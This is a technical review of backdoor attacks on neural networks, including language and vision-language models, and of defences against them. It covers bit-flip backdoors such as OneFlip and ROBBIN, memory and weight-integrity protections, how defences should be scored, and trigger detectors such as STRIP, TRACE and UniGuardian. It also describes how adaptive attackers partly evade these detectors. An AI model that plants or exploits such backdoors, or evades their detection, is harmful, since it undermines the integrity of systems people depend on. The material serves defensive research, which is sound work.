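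Roy's group also repeated OneFlip on the same three modules and found much more damage than OneFlip's designers had reported. On the most vulnerable module, ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell to 64.2% and the ASR was only 66.7%. VGG-16's clean accuracy was between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module. The comparison may disadvantage OneFlip, because Roy's group gave both attacks the same trigger size and position, while OneFlip's designers had optimised the trigger's shape as well. Even so, the results suggest that the loss of 0.06 points holds only when few other bits flip. ROBBIN does not try to keep the number of flips low, and changed 70 to 86 bits in the 8-bit ResNet-20.

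(Roy and colleagues describe the 84 and 12 flips of TBT and ProFlip as results for ResNet-20. The original papers say ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights.)

### How much the trigger does by itself

The attacker computes the trigger to push the network towards the target class, so the trigger can work to some extent without any bit flips. Chen and colleagues found that ProFlip's trigger alone had an ASR of 51.0% on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and that the 12 flips added 47 percentage points. On VGG-16, the trigger alone reached 84.6%, and 16 flips raised this to 94.8%. Most of the attack's success on VGG-16 therefore came from an ordinary adversarial patch covering about a tenth of the image.

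ROBBIN's trigger also partly works on unmodified weights, sending 62% of images to the target class on the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% on the full-precision one. An attack success rate of 90% therefore overstates the effect of the bit flips. The difference between the success rates with and without the flips would be a fairer measure.

### What the attacker must have

According to the OneFlip project page by Li and colleagues, an attacker needs vulnerable memory, a program on the same machine, knowledge of the model, and inputs that carry the trigger. Knowing the model means having its weights and a small set of ordinary inputs, which is much harder when a company keeps the model private.

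The requirement that the attacker share a machine with the model is often the stricter condition. A model on a company's own server, with no outside users, is exposed only to an attacker who has already broken in and who may have simpler ways to do harm. Models on shared cloud servers and edge devices are more exposed.

These attacks also depend on the type of memory. The OneFlip and ROBBIN experiments used the main memory of desktop computers, whereas large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused many bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, but none on the GPUs they tried with high-bandwidth memory, which most data-centre AI chips use. Future attacks may overcome this limit.

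Some of the other requirements have already weakened for attackers who only want to break a model. *ObfusBFA (2025)* distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted ones, which change the answers to chosen inputs and leave the rest correct. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) carried out an untargeted attack knowing the architecture but not the weights. On a real machine, the attack brought the median accuracy of six image and audio classifiers and four language models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

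Abumandour and colleagues' attack does not give an attacker a backdoor. It can use almost any flip in a sensitive part of the model because it only has to cause serious damage. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, and the attacker has to match the trigger to particular weights. Fine-tuning the model after the attacker has obtained a copy may therefore stop the backdoor from working, because it changes the weights. But partial knowledge of the model may sometimes be enough. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a bit-flip backdoor for "gray-box" networks, which the attacker knows only in part.

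### Checking the weights

The most direct check is to compare a fingerprint of the weights in memory with one from the original file, as Fogel's group does for templates. If the fingerprints differ, the operator can reload the clean file, which removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy. But each check has to read all the weights, so frequent checks of a large model take time, and a backdoor can work undetected between checks.

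A check for a backdoor has to use the copy of the model that is answering queries. Roy and colleagues point out that auditors who reload the model from storage will examine a clean copy, in which no detector can find a backdoor.

A newer method, *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), corrects flips as well as detecting them. It uses parity bits, which are extra bits calculated from the data that let a decoder locate and repair errors. Parity bits normally take up additional memory, but *SANAI* stores them in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly matter, and uses them to protect the high-order bits of more sensitive layers. A secret key determines which weights share a set of parity bits, so an attacker without the key cannot easily concentrate more errors in one set than the decoder can repair.

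In tests with random errors, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers had flipped. The defence reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 93–98% to at most 8%. In a hardware design, the checking circuit added 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its power use, with no extra memory and no delay. Rahaman and colleagues describe this circuit as detecting flips, so the figures may not include the overhead of repairing them.

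It is less clear how well SANAI would stop a backdoor. The targeted attack in that test uses no trigger, although the decoder can correct a flip regardless of its purpose. A more serious problem is the choice of layers. For image classifiers, SANAI selects layers by flipping random bits in each one and protects those where accuracy falls most, usually 20% to 40% of the weights. A backdoor attacker looks for flips that barely affect accuracy, and both TBT and OneFlip change the last layer. If that layer seems robust to random errors, SANAI may leave it unprotected. The method also assumes that no errors reach the layers where the parity is hidden.

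Chen and colleagues tried to make useful bit flips harder to find by storing the most vulnerable weights as factors that the computer multiplies. This reduced ProFlip's attack success rate on ResNet-18 from 97.9% to 73.7%, even when the attacker used 111 flips instead of 12. With the same defence, the rate on VGG-16 was still 90.4%.

### Protecting the memory

Error-correcting memory covers all stored data. On the workstation GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, it takes up 6.25% of memory and slows programs by up to 10%. It corrects any single flip within a 16-byte block and detects double flips, so it would undo the one flip that OneFlip relies on. But Lin's group produced some double and triple flips within a block. A double flip forces the GPU to reset, which would clear a backdoor from its memory. A triple flip can go undetected, so error correction makes a backdoor much harder to set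 up on these GPUs but does not rule it out. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also alert an administrator to an attack.

Roy and colleagues propose keeping model weights out of memory pages with known vulnerable cells. This needs no new hardware, but it excludes from 7.1% of pages on their least vulnerable module to 60.9% on the most vulnerable. On the module in between, where it excluded 36.7% of pages, it restored ResNet-20's clean accuracy to 91%. Since ROBBIN needs no more than 130 pages, excluding only the most vulnerable pages might provide much of the benefit while giving up less memory, though an attacker who knew which pages were excluded could look for others.

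Excluding every known vulnerable page lowered the ASR only to the level the trigger reaches without any weight changes. Protecting the weights cannot reduce it further, because they are already correct. Stopping the remaining attacks requires a defence that acts on the triggered inputs.

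## How a defence is scored

A fair test of a defence must report both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, because a worthless defence can score perfectly on one of them. A filter that rejects every input reduces ASR to zero but makes the service useless. Doing nothing preserves clean accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place. A defence can also score well on both measures and still have serious faults.

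### A detector in numbers

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 95%. A detector in front of it rejects 90% of triggered inputs, but also 5% of clean ones. Assume that it is equally likely to reject an input whether or not the model would have answered correctly (or, for triggered inputs, given the attacker's answer). Count every rejection as a failure, for the user and the attacker alike. Then

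$$\text{CA} = 0.92 \times 0.95 = 87.4\%, \qquad \text{ASR} = 0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$$

The loss of 4.6 points depends on both assumptions. If the detector rejected only clean inputs that the model would have got wrong, clean accuracy would stay at 92%. If it rejected only clean inputs that the model would have got right, clean accuracy would fall to 87%. In the 4.6-point case, accuracy on the accepted inputs is still 92%, so a paper that reports only this figure makes the detector appear not to reduce accuracy.

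Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the detector's usefulness does. If 100 of a million requests carry the trigger, the detector catches 90 of them and raises 49,995 false alarms on the rest, so about one alarm in 560 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% instead of 5%. The detector cuts the number of successful attacks from 95 to about 10, but it also makes the service refuse nearly 46,000 requests that it would have answered correctly. A photo-sorting app could not justify that many false alarms. A payment system might, especially if it sent flagged requests to a slower second check instead of refusing them.

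Some researchers combine the two rates into a single score. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses the Defense Efficacy Rate, which ranges from 0 to 1. To calculate it, researchers usually subtract the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in ASR, add one, and divide the result by two.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Combined score |
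|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |
| The detector above | 87.4% | 9.5% | 0.90 |

Both worthless defences score about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks. The score also weights a percentage point of clean accuracy and a percentage point of attack success equally, even when ordinary requests outnumber triggered ones ten thousand to one.

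### The score sheet

A full evaluation needs more entries than these.

| What to measure | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates, before and after the defence | On the same test inputs | An attack that hardly worked in the first place |
| Clean accuracy with no attack | Run the defence on a clean system | The cost to users whom nobody attacks |
| Accuracy on triggered inputs | Compare the answers with the true labels | Wrong answers other than the attacker's |
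| How often the target appears anyway | Try the trigger on a clean model, and the attacked model without the trigger | "Success" that the backdoor did not cause |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | At the same threshold | A detector that flags too much |
| Running time | Against the undefended system on the same hardware | A defence too slow to use |
| Variation between runs | Repeat the whole experiment | A lucky result |
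| Results against an adaptive attacker | Let the attacker design around the defence | Protection that depends on secrecy |

The test with no attack matters most for a defence that runs all the time, since most of the systems it protects may never face an attack. The tests of ICLShield left it out, but *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The paper's defence, SafeTime, looks for poisoned stretches in the data used to train models that forecast, for example, traffic or electricity demand. On clean data, it wrongly flagged 16 of 1,177 channels (separate streams of measurements). Eight of these were among the 21 channels of the weather dataset, where forecasting error rose by 4.4%. On the other four datasets, the average rise was at most 0.22%.

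Detection results also need care, because a detector can score well on one measure and poorly on another. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering images, text and sound, tested a detector called STRIP on images, about a tenth of which carried a trigger. Against one attack, STRIP caught 98.9% of the triggered images, but it classified only 80.9% of all images correctly as triggered or clean. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 90% accurate. The published figures imply that STRIP wrongly flagged roughly 21% of the clean images, so about two thirds of its alarms were false, even though triggered images were far more common in the test than they would be on most real services.

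### Wrong answers the two rates miss

The attack success rate (ASR) falls whenever a model stops giving the attacker's answer, even if its new answer is also wrong. For example, a defence might stop a car from reading a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, but the car is hardly safer if it now reads the sign as a yield sign. Comparing the model's answers on triggered inputs with the true labels reveals these errors.

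Yu's group tested defences against a BadNets backdoor in an image classifier whose training data included some wrong labels. One defence was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean data. Another was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images seldom activate and then fine-tunes the model.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 94.9% | 4.3% |
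| Fine-tuning | 78.0% | 3.6% | 75.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 77.0% | 0.3% | 30.5% |

The two usual rates, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, don't measure whether a defended model classifies triggered images correctly. Fine-pruning had a lower ASR than fine-tuning and almost the same clean accuracy, but the fine-pruned model classified fewer than a third of the triggered images correctly, which would still satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the model.

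Accuracy on triggered inputs can also mislead when reported alone. When Yu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a backdoored language model that classified film reviews, its ASR fell to zero and its accuracy on triggered reviews rose to 100%, but its clean accuracy was 50.9%. The model was apparently giving every review the same label. There were only two labels, and the test excluded triggered reviews from the target class, so a model that always chose the other label would classify every triggered review correctly.

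Clean accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it averages over classes. If a defence costs one class $\delta$ percentage points and leaves the others alone, then with $C$ equally common classes the overall figure changes by only

$$\Delta\text{CA} = -\frac{\delta}{C}$$

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) measured accuracy on each class separately before and after repairing backdoored image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a pruning method called ANP cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 5.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points. Accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points, presumably because the neurons that carried the backdoor also helped to recognise genuine members of that class.

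Gains in some classes can also hide losses in others. On a traffic-sign dataset, another repair method, I-BAU, raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points while accuracy on one type of sign fell by 25 points. Checking only the attack's target class can miss these losses. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues studied, the target class was never the one that lost the most accuracy.

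Chance may explain some of the smaller losses, but a loss of 52 points is far too large for that. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad even if a repair only moves a few errors from one class to another.

A low ASR may also be temporary. Song's group cites earlier work in which backdoors that seemed gone returned quickly or lay dormant until an attacker reactivated them. Reloading the original weights removes a test-time backdoor made by flipping bits, but an attacker who still has access to the machine can flip the bits again.

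### What the trigger does without a backdoor

A trigger such as ROBBIN's may send many inputs to the target class even when nobody has altered the weights. A tester who expected a successful repair to bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had survived. To help separate the backdoor's effect from other causes, the tester can run the triggered inputs through a clean model and run the same inputs without the trigger through the attacked model.

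In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of trained image classifiers and computed a matching trigger, then showed the same triggered images to the clean originals and the backdoored versions. The backdoored models gave the target answer for 85% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while the clean models did so for 0% to 96%.

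For one pair of blood-cell types, the attack success rate was zero on the clean vision transformer and 89% on the backdoored one, so the backdoor caused all of the successes. For cars that the attacker wanted labelled as trucks, the rate was 91% on a clean vision transformer and 95% on a backdoored one. The margins of error were 6 and 4 points respectively, so there is no clear evidence that the backdoor had any effect. Reporting only the backdoored rates would make the car attack look stronger.

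*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also measures the ASR on the same triggered inputs before and after someone edits a model's weights. It also measures the share of ordinary inputs from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to the target class. This detects a model that has become biased towards the target with or without the trigger, as seems to have happened when BadTemplate attacked Mistral-Small's spam filter.

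The rate without the trigger matters for language models too, because they may sometimes show the attacker's target behaviour anyway. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after another. In one setting, where the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, it did so 89% of the time with the trigger and 18% without. Because the 18% was the model's own behaviour, a defence that removed the backdoor completely and changed nothing else would still leave an ASR of about 18%.

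Obioma and colleagues subtract the rate without the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect:

$$I = \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}$$

This correction is necessary because forecasts have no classes. In these tests, an attack succeeds if the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to what really happened, and an inaccurate forecast can meet that condition by luck. The effect was also measured on models trained on clean data. The table shows averages for two attacks, BackTime and TDBA.

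| Attack and model | With trigger | Without trigger | Implanted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, poisoned model | 79.5% | 15.1% | 64.4 |
| BackTime, clean model | 23.0% | 11.5% | 11.5 |
| TDBA, poisoned model | 54.0% | 35.5% | 18.5 |
| TDBA, clean model | 48.9% | 28.2% | 20.7 |

BackTime clearly plants a backdoor. TDBA has an ASR of 54%, but on these averages hardly any of its success comes from poisoning the data, because its trigger moves the clean model's forecasts towards the target slightly more than it moves the poisoned model's. Subtracting only the rate without the trigger would not have shown this, because it still leaves 18.5 points.

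A clean reference is often easier to obtain for test-time backdoors than for training-time ones, because a researcher can take the film off the camera, leave the attacker's inputs out of the batch, restore the publisher's chat template or reload the weights. Someone who downloads a backdoored model may have no clean version to compare it with. Nguyen and Nguyen reported a clean baseline for their attack on adaptation. Fogel and colleagues tested the clean and backdoored templates, each with and without the trigger phrase, which gives all four numbers needed for a full correction.

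A defence's results should still include the uncorrected ASR. It measures the danger to the user, who is no better off if the attacker's patch works without a backdoor. The corrected figure helps the defender decide what to fix. If most of the attack's success remains on a clean model, repairing the weights will not help much, and the defence has to deal with the trigger itself.

### What researchers report

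Few papers come close to reporting every measure used to score a defence. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

| Share of papers that | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Report the ASR | about 65% | about 80% |
| Report clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% |

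Part of the gap between the first two rows exists because some defences only judge whether a model contains a backdoor and never change its answers, so clean accuracy is not relevant to them. Even so, surprisingly few papers (fewer than half) report clean accuracy, given how little the ASR means without it. Only about 5% give the running time, and most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

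Across both kinds of conference, about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, which contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test against one. But the count doesn't measure how much effort went into those attacks, and researchers who want their defence to succeed have little reason to look for an attack that breaks it.

Obioma's group, for example, made a serious attempt to defeat SafeTime. They gave the attacker the defence's algorithm, settings and exact data, and let the attacker test each poisoned version privately and revise whatever the defence caught. When the attacker tried to keep all the poisoned channels, the defence reduced the implanted effect from between 61 and 95 points to at most 1.5, for attacks that kept the usual target or its average level. The attacker found one way through, on the electricity data. SafeTime detected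 95 of the 96 poisoned channels, so the attacker restored those 95 and kept only the one it had missed. In the more successful of two versions, the effect on that channel was 56.5 points without the defence and 55.9 with it. This result is more useful to an operator than a perfect score, because it shows what the defence fails to stop and what the attacker must give up.

The choice of test data is another weakness. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images with ten classes each. Only about a fifth were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

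### From small images to ImageNet

Abad's group ran about 3,000 experiments of their own to find out how much the test data matter. They tested about 15 defences against five training-time attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four kinds of network. The runs that succeeded took more than 170 days of computing time.

Several defences did well on MNIST. PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% with an ASR below 10%, and NAD kept it between about 92% and 99% with an ASR of 10% to 18%. If the test images included the target class, an ASR of 10% could mean that the defence had removed the backdoor completely.

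The table gives results on the harder datasets. Where it lists two numbers, the first is clean accuracy and the second is the ASR. Both are averages over attacks and networks when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with no attack | CIFAR-100, under attack | ImageNet-1K, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | While the model is in use | 82.4% | 82.2% / 87.9% | 76.9% / 69.0% |
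| Scale-Up | While the model is in use | 62.4% | 61.2% / 78.0% | 19.0% / 87.1% |
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| AIBD | After training | 3.6% | 2.8% / 17.4% | Did not finish |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 62.2% / 22.0% | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.3% | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
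| CBD | During training | 44.1% | 46.4% / 13.2% | 30.5% / 58.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 69.1% | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| Compatibility clustering | Before training | 69.2% | 66.7% / 80.0% | Did not finish |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

Without a defence or an attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 79.9%. Most of the defences lowered it considerably even without an attack. PDB lost about 8 points and NAD about 12, while I-BAU halved the accuracy and AIBD left almost none of it. ABL and Reback, which are not in the table, had accuracies of 79.9% and 28.9%. BadExpert's 82.4% is higher than the undefended average, but this probably does not mean that it improved the models, because some runs failed and the averages may cover different networks.

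Without a defence, the ASR averaged about 74% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, counting only the attacks that worked on each dataset. On CIFAR-100, BadExpert and compatibility clustering kept most of the accuracy but left the backdoor working. Spectral Signatures did much the same but lost more accuracy. AIBD reduced the ASR to 17.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 2.8%. NAD and PDB offered the best balance on average on CIFAR-100. Both cut the ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers, but they did much worse against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct.

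On ImageNet-1K, the model defended with I-BAU had an ASR of only 4.4%, but it classified fewer than one in fifty clean images correctly. NAD's clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Its ASR was also 50% when no data had been poisoned. With no backdoor present, that figure can only come from damaged models that gave the target answer regardless of the input. The comparison with a clean model is meant to detect such failures.

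Metasift was the only defence that did well on ImageNet-1K, but it was among the worst on CIFAR-100. NAD succeeded on CIFAR-100 and failed on ImageNet-1K, so for both defences, performance on the smaller dataset did not predict performance on the larger one. Metasift works by picking out clean training examples, so it would not help against a test-time backdoor.

Repeating an experiment can also change the result. Abad and colleagues tested each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. A difference of a few points between two defences in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Small test sets add uncertainty. If none of 200 triggered inputs succeeds, the true ASR could still be as high as about 1.5%.

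Compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB were ruled out because they failed to finish within ten hours. Some of the other defences took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, so timing a defence only on backdoored models can understate its running time. For defences that run while a model is in use, the delay to each request matters more than the total running time.

These experiments probably make some defences look worse than they are. Abad's group ran each defence with its default settings, which its designers had often chosen for other data, and acknowledges that tuning would have helped several. A defence that ruins a model even with no attack, as AIBD did on CIFAR-100, may just be badly set up. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot tune a defence by measuring the ASR, so default settings may be close to what people would use in practice.

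The experiments cover only images and only backdoors planted in training. Nine of the eleven defences in the table act on the training data, the training process or the trained model before anyone uses it, when a test-time backdoor does not yet exist. The other two, BadExpert and Scale-Up, examine inputs while the model is running, and with default settings neither did much to stop the attacks.

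## Detecting triggered inputs

Scale-Up, which did little to stop the attacks in the 2025 review, belongs to a family of detectors that test each input while the model is in use. They change the input slightly, run the changed versions through the model and compare the outputs. If the input contains a trigger, the model often responds abnormally to these changes, because the trigger largely determines the answer. The service rejects the input if the response is abnormal enough.

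When a triggered input is altered, the model's output can be abnormally stable or abnormally sensitive. If the trigger remains, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer, even though the same change would have altered its answer to an ordinary input. If the change removes the trigger, the answer shifts far more than such a small edit should cause.

### From perturbation to threshold

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, described an early detector that looks for too much stability. It makes $N$ copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. For copy $n$, the model gives class $c$ a probability $p_{nc}$, and the image's score is the average entropy:

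$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{nc}\log_2 p_{nc}$$

A handwritten 8 blended with other digits confuses the model, so the entropy is high. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the model confidently answers 7 for almost every blend, so the entropy is low. (Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy. Blends that produced confident but different labels would also score low.)

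The defender has no triggered examples, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao's group fits a bell curve to the scores of clean images and rejects anything below a chosen percentile. A stricter threshold misses fewer triggers but rejects more clean images, as their results on MNIST digits with a small square trigger show:

| Clean images rejected | Entropy threshold | Triggered images missed |
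|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.058 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 0.046 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.026 | 1.85% |

Gao and colleagues write that STRIP always missed less than 1% of triggered inputs when it rejected 1% of clean ones, but the last row is an exception. On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images while rejecting 0.5% of clean ones. With ten blends per image, it added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took under 5 milliseconds. STRIP does worse when a trigger works only on images from certain classes. In that case, the scores of clean and triggered images still differ on average, but a defender without triggered examples cannot set a reliable threshold.

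Scale-Up multiplies the image's pixel values by several factors instead of blending, and measures how consistently the model labels the scaled copies. High consistency suggests a trigger.

Papers on newer detectors mostly report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how many clean inputs would be rejected or triggered inputs missed at a particular threshold. If clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold rejects 1% of clean inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of triggered inputs, one with 0.95 catches half, and one with 0.90 catches 30%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss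 many triggered inputs.

### Contrasting descriptions for CLIP

The CLIP model turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and matches each image with the text whose embedding is most similar. To classify an image, it compares the image with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish". In a backdoored CLIP model, the trigger moves the image's embedding close to the embedding of the text for the attacker's class.

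Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, change the texts instead of the image. For each class, GPT-4 writes several descriptions of its appearance and behaviour, and one short sentence that has nothing to do with it. The second text for "goldfish" is therefore the class name followed by something like a remark about a city street. Write $V(x)$ for the image's embedding, $D_c$ for the average embedding of the descriptions of class $c$, and $R_c$ for the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The score is

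$$\Omega(x) = \sum_c \Big[\cos\big(V(x), D_c\big) - \cos\big(V(x), R_c\big)\Big]$$

where the cosine measures similarity. A clean image contains real content that fits descriptions differently from irrelevant text. A triggered image's embedding reflects a meaningless pattern, so changing the texts makes less difference and the score is lower. The defender needs only the embeddings, not the model's weights.

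Niu and colleagues compared this method with STRIP, Scale-Up and TeCo. TeCo corrupts the image with blur, noise and similar effects and checks how readily each one changes the label. The second column shows the average results across four attacks and three target classes on ImageNet. BadCLIP is an attack designed specifically for CLIP.

| Detector | Average AUROC | AUROC on BadCLIP | Time for 50,000 images |
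|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 0.96 | 0.69 | 3 minutes |
| TeCo | 0.91 | 0.44 | 638 minutes |
| Scale-Up | 0.72 | 0.67 | 9 minutes |
| STRIP | 0.44 | 0.79 | 254 minutes |

BDetCLIP is fast because it processes each image only once. Triggers that cover the whole image bring STRIP's average AUROC below 0.5, with scores as low as 0.11. Blending in a second photograph probably obscures such a trigger and so affects triggered images more than clean ones. But STRIP did best against BadCLIP, so no detector was best against every attack. Fine-tuning the backdoored model with a repair method raised BDetCLIP's AUROC on BadCLIP to 0.91, although that method alone left the attack working 90% of the time.

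The effect on clean images is less clear, because Niu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They set the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images. If that set has $n$ images and new clean images resemble them, the expected false-alarm rate is $1/(n+1)$, or 1% for 99 images. Adding images lowers the threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more triggers. Detection also weakened on one attack when the irrelevant sentences grew from at most 10 words to at most 30, with the AUROC falling from 0.89 to 0.64. Niu and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it, though they acknowledge that someone could use their findings to get around the defence.

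### Ghost objects and missing ones

An object detector labels many things in one image, so an attacker can do more than cause a single wrong label. A trigger can make the detector report a person who isn't there or miss a real one. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which runs one test for each kind of attack.

TRACE finds false objects by faintly blending different backgrounds into the image and measuring how much the model's confidence in each object varies. Models rely on context, so confidence in a real car usually changes when the scene looks less like a road. If the model detects an object only because of a trigger, its confidence stays steady. Confidence in stop signs is also unusually steady because they all look alike, so TRACE compares objects that have steady scores with reference pictures and ignores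 those that match.

Vanished objects have no confidence score to measure. TRACE therefore uses the steadiness of stop signs as a probe, pasting small ones at many points in the image. Near a trigger that hides objects, the model stops detecting the pasted sign. When the sign covers the trigger, the sign reappears in the output, and so may the object that the trigger was hiding. TRACE combines the two results as

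$$\text{Trace}(x) = \sigma\big(F(x)\big) - \sigma\big(B(x)\big)$$

where $F$ is the variation as the sign moves, $B$ is the lowest variation of any remaining object across backgrounds, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. A high score suggests a trigger.

To use TRACE, the defender needs the model's outputs with confidence scores and some public images, but no weights or training data. Across seven attacks, TRACE's average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the model and dataset. Detector Cleanse, an earlier method for object detectors, averaged 0.63 to 0.66, and Scale-Up did no better than guessing. TRACE's scores still suggest that a threshold with few false alarms would miss many triggers. Zhang and colleagues do not report the model's detection accuracy on clean images after rejections. The recommended settings, 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting,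 add roughly 80 runs of the model per image.

The TRACE paper tests an adaptive attacker who knows TRACE and controls the model's training. This attacker adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for responding to TRACE's changes the same way with and without the trigger. The table shows the AUROC and the ASR as the weight on that term increases.

| Weight on evasion | False object, AUROC / ASR | Vanished object, AUROC / ASR | Wrong label, AUROC / ASR |
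|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94 / 97.5% | 0.85 / 89.3% | 0.93 / 94.7% |
| 0.00005 | 0.88 / 94.4% | 0.79 / 84.1% | 0.89 / 93.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 / 84.3% | 0.58 / 75.2% | 0.70 / 81.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.62 / 73.3% | 0.59 / 58.3% | 0.61 / 68.1% |

The attacks only partly evaded detection, and evasion lowered their success rate. Zhang's group treats this as a failure for the attacker, but that overrates the defence, because an AUROC of about 0.6 is close to guessing and the attacks still worked more than half the time. For attacks that make objects vanish, a weight of 0.0001 gives the attacker the best trade-off, with 75% success against a detector that barely works.

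### Replacing the question

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. Its method, Trap on Text, keeps the image but replaces every word of the question with random ones. A normal model then gives a different answer and becomes less certain. If the image contains a trigger that always produces "I can't answer this question", the answer hardly changes.

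The detector checks for a phrase that appears in both answers and for output entropy that stays nearly the same after the replacement. Rong's group calls this a black-box method, but the entropy calculation requires the probabilities of each output word, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, fine-tuned on two question-answering datasets with 10% poisoned examples. The detector cut the attack success rate from 91–100% to at most 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. When only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, up to 4.8% of attacks got through. About the same share got through when the attacker varied the wording of the target answer.

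These are the best results here on both rates, but the tasks probably helped, because the answers in these datasets depend heavily on the question. The answer to a request such as "describe this picture" depends mostly on the image, so a clean model might give a similar description even after the detector scrambled the request. The entropy test might prevent a false alarm in that case, but Rong and colleagues did not test such requests.

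### Masking words in a prompt

The detector that Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) presented in *UniGuardian* looks for too much sensitivity. The language model first answers the original prompt. The detector then makes many versions of the prompt with a few words masked in each, and measures how much every version changes the scores that the model gives to possible words at each point in that same answer. If a mask happens to hide the trigger, the attacker's answer suddenly becomes much less likely, and that version stands out. With $S_i$ for the average squared shift in version $i$, the prompt's suspicion score is

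$$\max_i \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{sd}(S)}$$

By default, a prompt of $L$ words gets $2L$ versions with about $L^{0.3}$ masked words in each. A 118-word prompt, for example, gets 236 versions with four masked words each. Masking more words would hide the trigger more often but also damage ordinary prompts.

The method needs no training, but it requires access to the model's internal word scores, so it suits the company that runs the model. Generating an answer and checking the prompt took a total of 4 to 7 seconds on a 32-billion-parameter model and 8 to 15 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model.

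| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Backdoor planted in training | 0.94–1.00 |
| Human-written jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules | 0.96–0.99 |
| Backdoor rule placed in the prompt | 0.93–0.96 |
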